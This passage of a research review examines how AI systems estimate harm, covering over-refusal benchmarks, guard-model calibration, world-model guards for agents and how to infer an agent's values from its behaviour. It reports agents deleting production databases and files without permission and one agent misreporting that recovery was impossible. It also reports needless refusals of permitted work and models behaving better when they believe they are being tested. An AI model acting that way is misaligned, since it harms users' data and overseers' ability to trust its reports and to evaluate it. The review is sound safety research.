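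Different thresholds could explain much of that contrast, but some models were also better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B missed about as many harmful tasks as Llama-3-8B (16.8%) but had far fewer needless refusals (46.2%). "Blindness" overstates what the benchmark found, because a model that judged requests by wording alone would have had a 100% rate of both errors, and none came close to that. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their error rates may not apply to the latest assistants.

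Wu and colleagues also conclude that training models to reason at length makes the problem worse, mainly by increasing needless refusals. Qwen3-30B fits this pattern, with a needless-refusal rate of 38.2% in its ordinary version and 57.5% in its reasoning version. But three reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 don't, because they refused fewer than 10% of the harmless tasks and missed 68–84% of the harmful ones.

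### Training on consequences

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce both errors by fine-tuning two models on 4,000 examples in which a larger model reasons about the consequences of a request before replying. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on examples with ordinary safety reasoning, and on the same examples with the reasoning removed.

| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B: missed harms | Qwen2.5-7B: needless refusals | Mistral-7B: missed harms | Mistral-7B: needless refusals |
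|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 26.0% | 70.1% | 17.3% |
| Replies without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% | 8.7% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 20.0% | 51.3% |

Reasoning about consequences led to fewer missed harms and fewer needless refusals than ordinary safety reasoning, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points. Compared with the original models, it greatly reduced missed harms but doubled or tripled needless refusals, so much of the effect looks like a lower threshold for refusing. On XSTest, a separate set of harmless requests with sensitive words, Qwen answered 70.6% of requests, up from 65.6%, and Mistral answered 67.9%, down from 70.7%.

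Both models improved on CB-Bench's combined score, which weights missed harms and needless refusals about equally. In real use, however, harmless requests that sound alarming may be far more common than harmful ones that sound mild. If they were 100 times as common, the fine-tuning would improve Qwen only if a missed harm were more than about 62 times as bad as a needless refusal.

A simpler experiment gives better evidence that attention to consequences helps when persuasive wording is the problem. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen harmful requests in persuasive language, and it complied with 72.8% of them. Telling it to consider safety reduced this to 35.0%, and telling it to consider consequences reduced it to 27.0%. The instruction about consequences worked no better than the one about safety against two attacks that don't depend on persuasive wording.

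### Guard models that react to phrases

Guard models can make the same mistake. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) showed guard models each request a tenth at a time. The guards' estimated probability of harm often jumped from low to nearly 100% when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, whatever the rest of the request was about. On harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about killing mosquitoes, WildGuard was right 77% of the time and the smallest version of Granite Guardian only 28%.

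In each of 250 tests, the researchers also paired one safe reply with both a safe request and an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard labeled the reply unsafe 42 percentage points more often when the request was unsafe, and WildGuard 31 points more often, though a guard that judged only the reply would have given the same label in both cases. Guards like these might block an assistant's refusal because the request it refused was unsafe.

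Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and how likely it would be if it were safe. It does this by hiding parts of the text and measuring how well a language model can fill them in under each label. The score is

s = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe),

and the estimated probability of harm is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). Every word of the text can affect the score, so a single phrase should have less influence. In the test with paired requests, LLaDA-Guard's rate of unsafe verdicts rose by only 6 points.

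This formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If a text is 7.4 times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe", the formula gives an 88% probability that it is unsafe. But if only 1% of requests are unsafe, the correct probability is about 7%. Operators can adjust for this if they know how common unsafe requests are. Otherwise, a guard model that is well calibrated on a benchmark full of harmful requests may greatly overestimate the probability that ordinary requests are harmful.

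### How well calibrated guard models are

Guard models classify requests and replies as harmful or safe. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks and found them overconfident. Several made most of their predictions with 90–100% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the lowest average ECE of any guard was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for replies. WildGuard classified requests well even when attackers had disguised them, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its ECE on those requests was 34.9%.

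LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875 over seven benchmarks, the lowest of the 13 guards that Lek and colleagues compared. Llama Guard 3 was only slightly worse at 0.0951, while WildGuard averaged 0.109 and the largest Qwen3Guard averaged 0.138. LLaDA-Guard's ECE ranged from 0.019 to 0.160 across the benchmarks.

Comparisons between papers are much less reliable. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 0.288 for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, while *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.045 for the same guard and benchmark. Lek and colleagues used the guard's strict mode, which may explain some of the difference. The fall from 14.4% to 8.75% therefore doesn't measure how much guards have improved since 2024.

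An average gap can also hide confident errors, which are especially dangerous if nobody reviews the guard's verdicts. Lek and colleagues therefore measured how often each guard was wrong with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard had a low rate of these errors. Qwen3Guard's rate was much higher, although it was the best at ranking texts by danger.

Negative log-likelihood also penalizes confident errors heavily. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability given to the correct label, so an error made with 90% confidence scores 2.3 and one made with 99.99% confidence scores 9.2. LLaDA-Guard scored 0.33, while Llama Guard 4 scored 1.69, even though its ECE was lower than that of any Qwen3Guard model. A guard that always gave each label a probability of 50% would have scored 0.69.

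### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Guard models can become badly miscalibrated on new kinds of input. Pham and colleagues tested guards on three benchmarks covering records of AI agents at work and cases with custom safety policies. Every publicly available guard they tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30 points on at least one benchmark. The guard they used as a starting point had an ECE of 2 to 9 points on standard requests and replies, but 40 to 49 points on the new benchmarks.

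The UniGuard method presents a guard model with the same case in several formats, such as a request, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. During training, it compares the guard's confidence in one format with the average probability the guard gives to the correct label in the others. Differences of up to 5 points carry no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows with the square of the difference and is twice as heavy for overconfidence as for underconfidence. The trained guard had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.9 points on the new benchmarks.

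The calibration penalty helped most, in practice, with deciding which cases to send to a person. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of cases itself. In the new benchmarks, the guard decided only 34–42% of cases without the penalty and 73–78% with it. An operator who expected to review at most 200 of every 1,000 cases would have received about 580 to 660 without the penalty and about 220 to 270 with it.

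The guard without the penalty was more accurate on the cases it decided, with F1 scores of 80–88% against 67–82%, partly because it decided only the easiest ones. An operator with plenty of reviewers might still prefer it, but would have to reset the threshold for each new kind of input.

Some operators can't check a guard's errors because privacy rules prevent people from reading users' messages. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict was correct. They tested these models on 13 datasets, each time leaving the test dataset out of the training data. Even the best-calibrated model had an average ECE of 0.206, meaning its probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average.

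The models' ranking of verdicts was more useful than their stated probabilities. The same model had an AUROC of 0.78 for separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. About a third of all Qwen3Guard's verdicts were wrong, but with another of the models, an operator could have accepted about 36% of them with a 10% error rate among those accepted. Finding the right cutoff requires some cases with known answers, though, because the stated probabilities can't be taken literally.

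The three guards in that study missed 46–59% of the inputs they should have flagged. Many of the datasets contain prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. Guards trained mainly on harmful content may have no category for these.

### Refusals that don't come from a harm estimate

Some needless refusals may have little to do with predicted harm. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had a justified exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates against families. They tested 18 versions of models from seven model families on 1,290 invented cases, including some with fair rules for comparison.

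The models failed to help with 75.4% of the requests about indefensible rules, refusing outright or offering only sympathy and alternatives. Some of the requests called for dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into a computer system, but the models also declined 59.6% of those that didn't. They distinguished between indefensible and fair rules to some extent, since they helped with only 4.2% of requests to evade fair rules.

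In 57.5% of their replies about indefensible rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, but they often declined the request anyway. The researchers conclude that the models can recognize a bad rule but don't act on that judgment. The language model that graded the replies found such discussion more often than human reviewers did, so the true share is probably lower.

A harm estimate could still have caused many of these refusals. The grader marked about 70% of the unhelpful replies as mentioning a separate harm, such as legal trouble for the user, though the researchers think this figure is too high. A model also has only the user's side of the story, and may decline because it could be false. But some developers may simply want their models to avoid helping people break rules, which would be a value disagreement.

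*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by examining the internal activity of several models at two points in the input. At the end of the user's request, the activity reflected whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, just before the reply, it reflected whether the model was going to refuse. When a model refused a harmless request, its activity resembled that for other harmless requests at the first point and that for other refused requests at the second.

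They then altered this activity while asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal changed the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No". In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal signal may mainly produce refusal-like words. The signal could therefore have favored "No" whatever the model's estimate of harm, which makes the second result less convincing.

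Wu and colleagues found a similar gap with a different method. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using only requests whose wording and task were both harmful or both harmless. They then tested it on requests where only the wording or only the task was harmful. The classifier identified the harmful tasks almost perfectly from the model's middle layers, though less well from later ones. The model had the information it needed to recognize harmful tasks but didn't use it consistently in its replies.

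Needless refusals may also work differently from justified ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests share one internal pattern across tasks, while the pattern for needless refusals varies with the task. If so, lowering a single harm score would be a poor way to prevent needless refusals.

Refusal is sometimes connected to harm, however. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that refusals in one model, OLMo-3, depend on a narrow signal of harm but not on most of the information behind the model's moral judgments. A model like this could recognize that a rule is unjust and still refuse to help someone break it. But refusals in a Llama model drew on broader moral information.

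When a model represents a request as harmless but refuses it anyway, correcting its harm estimate won't change the outcome. Developers would need to make the decision depend more closely on the estimate. *HARC* (2026) proposes training that links the two. Zhao and colleagues used the model's harm estimate directly as a guard, and it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests written in persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

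## Agents predicting the effects of their own actions

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car-rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent had been doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. It ran into a problem with its credentials and, without asking, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions.

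When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It hadn't checked whether the live service used the same volume, and it hadn't read Railway's documentation. Its instructions were never to guess, and never to run destructive commands in Git (a tool that tracks versions of code) unless the user asked for them. The second rule doesn't literally cover storage volumes, but the agent counted the deletion as a violation. The agent wrote this explanation after the deletion, so it may not describe what led to the command.

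*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, also suggests that agents often have a wrong model of how "production" differs from "staging". Railway had made the effects of a deletion harder to predict, because someone who deleted a volume from its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. PocketOS at first had to restore a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to the API.

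If the guess had been right, the agent would still have deleted something without permission, but it would have been test data, so it was the wrong prediction that made the mistake a disaster.

An agent from the coding company Replit made similar errors in July 2025, when it deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives. The database belonged to SaaStr, a community for business-software companies. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that this happened during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. SaaStr says that the agent ran destructive commands after its queries came back empty, and that it had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr had also wrongly assumed that the app had separate databases, when there was only one. After the deletion, the agent overestimated the damage and claimed that recovery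 was impossible, which nearly stopped SaaStr from getting its data back.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something") describes how Claude Code deleted a developer's files while clearing out a test copy of them. The developer had told it to leave the originals alone, but 614 folders in the copy pointed to the originals, and the agent followed these pointers. It deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, including 48,218 working files. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported another accidental deletion; the professor recovered the files from Dropbox.

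### What an agent can't see

A guard model that checks a reply can read the whole reply. An agent that is about to run a command can read the command, but the harm depends on the system it acts on, which the agent sees only in part. Its harm estimate should therefore average over the states the system might be in:

P(harm | a, o) = Σ P(s | o) × P(harm | s, a).

Here a is the action, o is what the agent has observed, and s is a possible state of the system. Suppose there is a 95% chance that staging has its own volume and a 5% chance that it shares one with the live service. If deleting a shared volume does harm 90% of the time and deleting a separate one never does, the probability of harm is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. With a threshold of 1%, the agent should ask. If it assumes the volume is separate, its estimate is zero and it goes ahead, even though it knows exactly what the delete command does.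 Looking up which services use the volume will correct this error, but thinking harder about the command won't.

A user's instruction may reveal even less than the command does. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sorted 150 high-risk tasks for phone agents by the source of the danger. In 14, the instruction itself was harmful, such as one to text somebody a death threat. In the other 136, the instruction looked innocent, such as one to check the latest post in a notes app, and the danger appeared only on the phone.

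Sometimes an agent can't tell what its last action did. For example, a payment request may time out even though the payment went through, so trying again would pay twice. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites an experiment by Li in which leading agents repeated a change to stored data in 56–74% of such uncertain cases.

An action can also lead to harm several steps later. An agent might open an internal report, draft a public summary and then publish it with people's private details still in it. Only the third action breaks a rule, so a check on the first would have to predict the other two to catch the harm. Longer predictions are also more likely to contain an error. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all the steps in a six-step prediction will be right about 74% of the time.

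### Predicting the next screen

One way to estimate an action's harm is to predict the state it leads to and then judge that state. SeerGuard does this for agents that operate a phone. It first checks the user's instruction. Then, before each tap or swipe, a world model takes the current screen and the proposed action, describes the next screen in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task. Yu and colleagues chose words over images because a safety decision depends on what changes, not on what the screen will look like.

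The world model is Qwen3-VL, a small model that reads text and images, fine-tuned on 148,000 examples. Records of risky phone use are scarce, so another language model generated some. In one, the task is to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, the action is to press the checkout button, and the predicted result is the payment page. The label is "unsafe" because the payment would be unauthorized. The prediction is surely correct, but the user asked for the shirt, so the label depends on how much confirmation a user should have to give. Training on such labels teaches the model a value judgment along with the predictions.

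The trained model answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 70.2% for the original Qwen3-VL, 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for people. A model that predicted screens better didn't necessarily detect risk better. A version of Qwen3-VL that other researchers had trained only to predict screens answered 71.4% correctly, slightly more than the original. But on a test of 102 safe and 102 unsafe records of phone use, it had an F1 score of 0.594, lower than the original's 0.667. SeerGuard's model scored 0.723.

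That score corresponds to catching about 81 of the 102 unsafe records and wrongly flagging about 41 of the safe ones. If only 10 of every 1,000 tasks were unsafe, a guard with the same error rates would catch 8 of them and raise about 400 false alarms. The model also saw each complete record, so this test measures its ability to recognize harm rather than predict it.

Yu and colleagues then had three agents attempt the 150 high-risk tasks and 100 low-risk ones. Their risk-cost score is

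α × (share of high-risk tasks completed) + (1 − α) × (share of low-risk tasks refused),

where α expresses how much worse a harmful completion is than a needless refusal. With α at 0.8, SeerGuard reduced the score from 0.347 to 0.135 for an agent based on Qwen3-VL. The paper reports the score for several values of α, which is enough to work out both shares:

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed: alone | With SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks refused: alone | With SeerGuard |
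|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 43% | 13% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 13% | 1% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 16% | 0% | 26% |

Most of the protection came from checking actions. For Qwen3-VL, screening instructions alone reduced harmful completions only from 43% to 38%, while checking actions alone reduced them to 13%.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common risky tasks are. They make up 60% of the benchmark. If they were 1% of the tasks a phone agent received, adding SeerGuard to GPT-5.1 would prevent about 2.5 harmful completions per 1,000 tasks and cause about 208 needless refusals. That would be an improvement only if a harmful completion were more than about 84 times as bad as a needless refusal.

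The check takes about 1.7 seconds per action, but benchmark tasks took slightly less time on average with SeerGuard (3.35 minutes, compared with 3.49 without it) because refusals ended some of them early.

These results show that a guard with a world model can prevent harm, but they do not establish that the predicted screens are the cause. The same training also taught the model to recognize risks, and no experiment removed only the predictions.

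### Advice and enforcement

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the predictions separately. They compared three ways of giving an agent access to a world model:

- With no prediction, the agent chooses its actions alone.
- With advisory prediction, the agent can ask the world model what a proposed action would lead to, and can ignore the answer.
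- With enforced prediction, a guard checks proposed actions and blocks those the world model considers too risky. The agent receives an explanation and proposes something else, which the guard checks again.

The researchers ran four agents in two simulated environments, one of office-style digital workflows with rules about access and private information, and one of household tasks. Each agent's own language model also served as its world model. In the digital workflows, they scored safety adherence (how well the agent kept to the rules) and task completion from 0 to 100:

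| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: advisory | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: advisory | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

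Enforced prediction made all four agents safer here, though three of them completed less of their work. Advisory prediction made two agents safer and two less safe. Qwen3.5-27B's drop in safety is probably real, because it happened again with two other world models. Its safety fell from 78.8 to 72.9 when Gemini-3.7-Flash made the predictions, and from 77.4 to 72.6 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash made them.

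In the household tasks, enforced prediction helped only one of the four agents. Without predictions, the agents completed 78–99% of tasks, but only 20–28% of their runs were both successful and confirmed as safe. Enforced prediction raised this share from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash, but lowered it from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and by one or two percentage points for the other two agents.

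Small differences in these results may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model in the household tasks, yet its share of safe successes was 27.5% when it didn't have the option and 22.0% when it did. The predictions can't have caused that drop, although being offered an extra tool might have.

Enforcement also increased the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) that agents used. Digital workflows averaged about 135,000 tokens without predictions, 288,000 with advisory predictions and 850,000 with enforced ones, which is 6.3 times as many as without predictions. In the household tasks, enforcement roughly tripled token use.

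The world model's advice failed partly because agents often didn't ask for it. They consulted the model in 25–47% of the digital workflows and in at most 16% of the household tasks. When they consulted it in the workflows, they changed their next action about nine times out of ten. But at most 20% of the recorded outcomes were corrections from an unsafe action to a safe one, and GPT-5.6-Terra had no such corrections.

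### How far ahead the predictions hold

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the predictions themselves were good enough by running seven models on recordings of agents at work. Each model received the start of a run and the next proposed action, then predicted whether that action or a later one would break a safety rule. The models predicted up to six actions ahead in the digital workflows and up to three in the household tasks.

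Many models had high accuracy but low recall, meaning they missed a large share of the actions that broke a rule. These misses had little effect on accuracy because most of the recorded actions were harmless. Several models with lower accuracy caught risks more consistently. When a model predicted a violation, it didn't always name the right rule.

For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action, though accuracy often stayed about the same. The decline wasn't steady, and some models recovered at later steps in the household tasks. Predicting the intermediate steps one by one didn't reliably fix the problem. For Qwen3.5-27B, it gave higher accuracy but lower recall than direct prediction at six actions ahead.

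Part of this decline comes from the test itself, because the correct answer for the sixth action depends on what the recorded agent went on to do. A model could understand the system perfectly and still fail by expecting a different choice. An agent predicting its own behavior might do better, but it would still have to foresee what it will do after results it hasn't seen yet.

The researchers tested each model both with the full rules for a task and with only rules extracted from a set of training examples. In the household tasks, they also tested it with only general safety advice. Recall sometimes improved with the full rules and tended to be weakest without them. For some of the missed risks, the model may therefore have foreseen the event but not known that it was forbidden.

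### When a correct prediction isn't enough

An accurate prediction prevents harm only if it changes what the agent does. Zhao and colleagues tested this by altering the world model's feedback under enforcement. They deleted the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or filler, or garbled its key words. In a fifth version, they reversed the prediction, so that risky actions appeared safe and vice versa.

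Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 when unrelated text replaced the explanation, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM-5.3-Flash also became safer and completed less when the explanation was missing, unrelated or garbled. Gemini-3.7-Flash did worse on both measures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a safety gain doesn't show that an agent has used the prediction's content.

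This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the first four changes left intact the world model's judgment of whether the action was risky. The guard could still use that judgment to block dangerous actions, even if the agent received a meaningless explanation. More likely, the judgment provides much of the safety, while the explanation helps the agent find an acceptable way to finish the task.

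Reversing the prediction also changed the judgment. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.1 for safety but 13.7 for completion, and Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 100 for safety but 4.7 for completion. The guard presumably blocked the many harmless actions, so the agents did almost nothing and broke few rules. A safety score alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a good harm model from one that is exactly wrong.

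The researchers also replaced the predictions with verified results. They ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, checked what happened against the safety rules, and gave the agent that feedback:

| Agent | Safety: predicted | Safety: verified | Completion: predicted | Completion: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
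| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |

Correct predictions made almost no difference to safety for two of the three agents, which suggests that wrong predictions were not the main cause of their remaining violations. Gemini-3.7-Flash gained ten points, so better predictions can help a great deal, but it still broke rules. The copy shows only the immediate effects of one action, and only those the available checks can detect, so an action can pass and still set up a violation three steps later.

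Records of individual runs show other ways in which foresight can fail to change an action. In one workflow without a world model, an agent making a group reservation noted that checking with the vendor first would be safer, but it submitted the reservation without waiting for the vendor's answer. In a workflow with a world model, an agent consulted the model before filing a compliance report because the filing was irreversible. The model predicted zero risk, so the agent filed the report, and the evaluator found that it had broken an access rule. The prediction was wrong, and the agent had treated it as confirmation of a report it had already prepared.

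In a household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it, so it proposed pouring again. This time the world model's prediction mentioned that the strip was still live but put the risk at 0.45. The guard blocked only actions with a predicted risk above 0.7, so it let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

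That threshold was as much at fault as the estimate. If the risk scores were calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 0.7 would be right only for someone who thought an accident was less than half as bad as a needless block (0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43). With any threshold below 0.45, the same estimate would have stopped the agent.

### Labeling tools by their effects

An agent doesn't have to predict everything about an action if the people who make its tools declare what each tool does. Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office called EffectWorld, in which every tool has one of four labels. A pure tool only calculates something, a read tool retrieves data, a write tool makes a change that the user can correct later, and a destructive tool does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as destructive because the user can't undo it once the recipients have read it.

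Each label comes with a rule. For destructive tools, the agent must propose the action and wait for the user to confirm it. In the PocketOS case, an agent that followed this rule would have asked before deleting the volume, regardless of what it had guessed about staging. Software can also use the labels to check a run, by replaying its calls and looking for destructive ones that the user never confirmed.

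Kovalenko and Redchych trained small open-weight models, mainly Qwen3-4B, on correct runs from EffectWorld mixed with public examples of tool use. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 53% of 498 familiar office tasks and made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. After training, it completed 99%, and the first trained version made no unconfirmed destructive calls.

Much of that caution didn't carry over to unfamiliar tools. In 547 online-shopping tasks with 17 tools that never appeared in training, the model's success rate rose from 74% to 83%, but its unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds also rose, from 7 to 24. When the task was to buy something, trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 cases, while the untrained model had usually asked. Unconfirmed actions also increased in three other small models, although these had fewer chances to make the mistake before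 training because they completed so few shopping tasks.

This is probably because the model never saw the labels. The checking software used them, but the model received only each tool's name, description and parameters, and general written rules such as asking before doing anything irreversible. So it could learn to confirm before using particular office tools without connecting the habit to what those tools do. Kovalenko and Redchych tried adding the labels to the tool descriptions and varying the tools' names during training. Unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance, though the model now confirmed half of its purchases instead of a third.

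Other changes to the training affected how readily the model acted. Teaching it to decline when none of the available tools suited the request made it better at declining, but its unconfirmed shopping calls rose to 64. Training on pairs of good and bad actions reduced these calls to 5, though success on the shopping tasks fell to 67%.

Labels also don't show an agent which object its action will affect. Some of the harder office tasks included a first name that two contacts shared, and the agent was supposed to ask which one the user meant. No version of Qwen3-4B passed these tasks, before or after training. When asked to schedule a meeting, the first trained version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 cases.

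## Wrong estimates compared with different values

Under the log-odds rule derived earlier, a system blocks an action when

true log-odds + e + ln R ≥ 0,

where e is the error in its harm estimate and R is its cost ratio. A wrong estimate and a different valuation shift the decision along the same scale, so researchers can compare how far each one shifts it.

To measure the errors, researchers could take a sample of cases and calculate ln(stated odds / true odds) for each. To measure the value differences, they could ask the people affected what cost ratio they would defend in the same cases, then take the logarithm of the system's ratio divided by theirs. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 5 and cost ratios typically differ by a factor of 3, the squared logarithms are about 2.6 and 1.2. The errors then account for about 68% of the total, if the two are independent.

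Nobody seems to have collected both sets of numbers for the same decisions. Yadav tried cost ratios from 2 to 10 in the moderation experiments, a fivefold range, but chose them without surveying anyone. If Meta's scores were calibrated, the thresholds it reportedly used for posts from Israel and Gaza imply cost ratios from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold range within one company.

Errors can be larger than that. When the model Yadav tested gave comments a score of 0.97, on average 49% of raters had called them toxic. A probability of 0.97 is odds of 32.3 to 1, and 0.49 is odds of 0.96 to 1, so the score overstates the odds by a factor of 34. A platform with a cost ratio of 5 that trusted the score would treat these comments the same way as a platform with accurate estimates and a cost ratio of about 170. The error was much smaller at a score of 0.5, which corresponded to 24% of raters and overstated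 the odds about threefold.

The larger error doesn't necessarily change more decisions. With cost ratios from 2 to 10, the threshold for removing a comment lies between 9% and 33%. Both 0.97 and 0.49 are above that range, so the platform removes the comment despite the 34-fold error. The threefold error does change the decision at a cost ratio of 2, because 0.5 is above the 33% threshold and 0.24 is below it. A fair comparison would therefore count the decisions changed by correcting the estimates and those changed by using another defensible cost ratio, and weight both by the losses involved.

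### What the rater average contains

The 34-fold figure depends on taking the rater average as the true probability of harm, but the rater studies showed that this average partly reflects disagreement over values.

The true error could therefore be larger or smaller. If a comment that half the raters flagged had a 10% chance of being a real threat, a score of 0.97 would overstate the odds by a factor of 291, but if the chance were 90%, the factor would be less than four.

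Bisharat and colleagues cite a 2022 argument that expected calibration error is unsound when people disagree, because the majority label is then not a valid reference point for the scores. Calibrating to the share of raters who chose each label avoids this problem, but it doesn't show why they chose as they did.

The model's score may contain a value judgment too, because developers sometimes train a model to overstate danger on purpose.

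### Why behavior isn't enough

A single action can't show whether the estimate or the cost ratio was wrong, as in the file-deletion example. A long record of actions helps less than one might expect. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for agents that plan with an internal model of the world.

They assume that the agent chooses whatever its model predicts will have the best outcome, and that in its training environment these predictions are correct. The observer sees every action and its result there. In their main example, an AI system recommends one of two treatments, and then has to advise patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen:

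| Internal model | Ordinary patients: treatment A works | Treatment B works | With the second drug: A works | B works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An agent with either model would recommend B to ordinary patients. For the new patients, one would recommend B and the other A, although both want patients to recover. If B is better, someone who saw an agent recommend A might conclude that it cared about something other than health, when it was only wrong about the effect of blood pressure.

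Bellot and colleagues calculate how much the observations narrow down the agent's preference for B over A in the new patients, which can range from −1 to 1. If the observer knows the agent's goal, the preference must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. If the agent has instead learned its own idea of health, which matches the recorded outcome at least 90% of the time when that outcome is good, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. With no assumption about how the agent's goal relates to the recorded one, the range is −1 to 1, so the observations provide no information about the preference.

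Beliefs about harm are also hard to infer. On the counterfactual account, B harms a patient who would have recovered with A but doesn't with B. Given the success rates for ordinary patients, the agent could believe that B harms none of these patients or that it harms 40% of them. Fairness is even harder to infer. An observer can never conclude from behavior alone that an agent intends to be unfair to a group, or that it is close to being fair.

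These limits apply when an observer passively watches an agent in one environment. Bellot and colleagues also show that the bounds become tighter if the observer knows how the agent's actions turn out in several environments, each with a different variable fixed by experiment. This is a reason to run experiments instead of collecting more records of ordinary use.

### Two tests

One test is to give the agent the true probability of harm, change nothing else, and see whether it acts differently. For example, an agent might delete a folder when the true chance of causing a loss is 3% and the user considers a loss 99 times as bad as a needless interruption. If the agent asks first once it knows the figure is 3%, its own estimate probably caused the mistake. If it still deletes the folder, either it treats a loss as less than about 32 times (97 / 3) as bad as a needless interruption, or it has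 ignored the number. The tester can then raise the stated probability until the agent stops. An agent that stops only at 10% is treating a loss as 9 times as bad as a needless interruption.

The other test changes only the stated costs. If the agent starts asking once the user says that a loss is as bad as 300 needless interruptions, it is acting as though the probability of a loss were 1/301, or about 0.3%. The true probability is 3%, so the agent has underestimated the odds by a factor of about 9. An agent that behaves the same whatever costs the user states isn't using them, and its own cost ratio remains unknown.

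Both tests depend on the agent accepting what the tester says, and it may not, since even verified predictions left two of three agents no safer in the experiments in the previous section. Mentioning a probability could also make the agent more careful by drawing attention to the danger. To control for this, the tester can also run a version that states the agent's own wrong estimate and compare the results.

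An agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulations of agentic misalignment, in which models harmed their own organizations, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. A test that looks artificial might therefore make an agent's values look better than they are.

### Harmful actions to protect a goal

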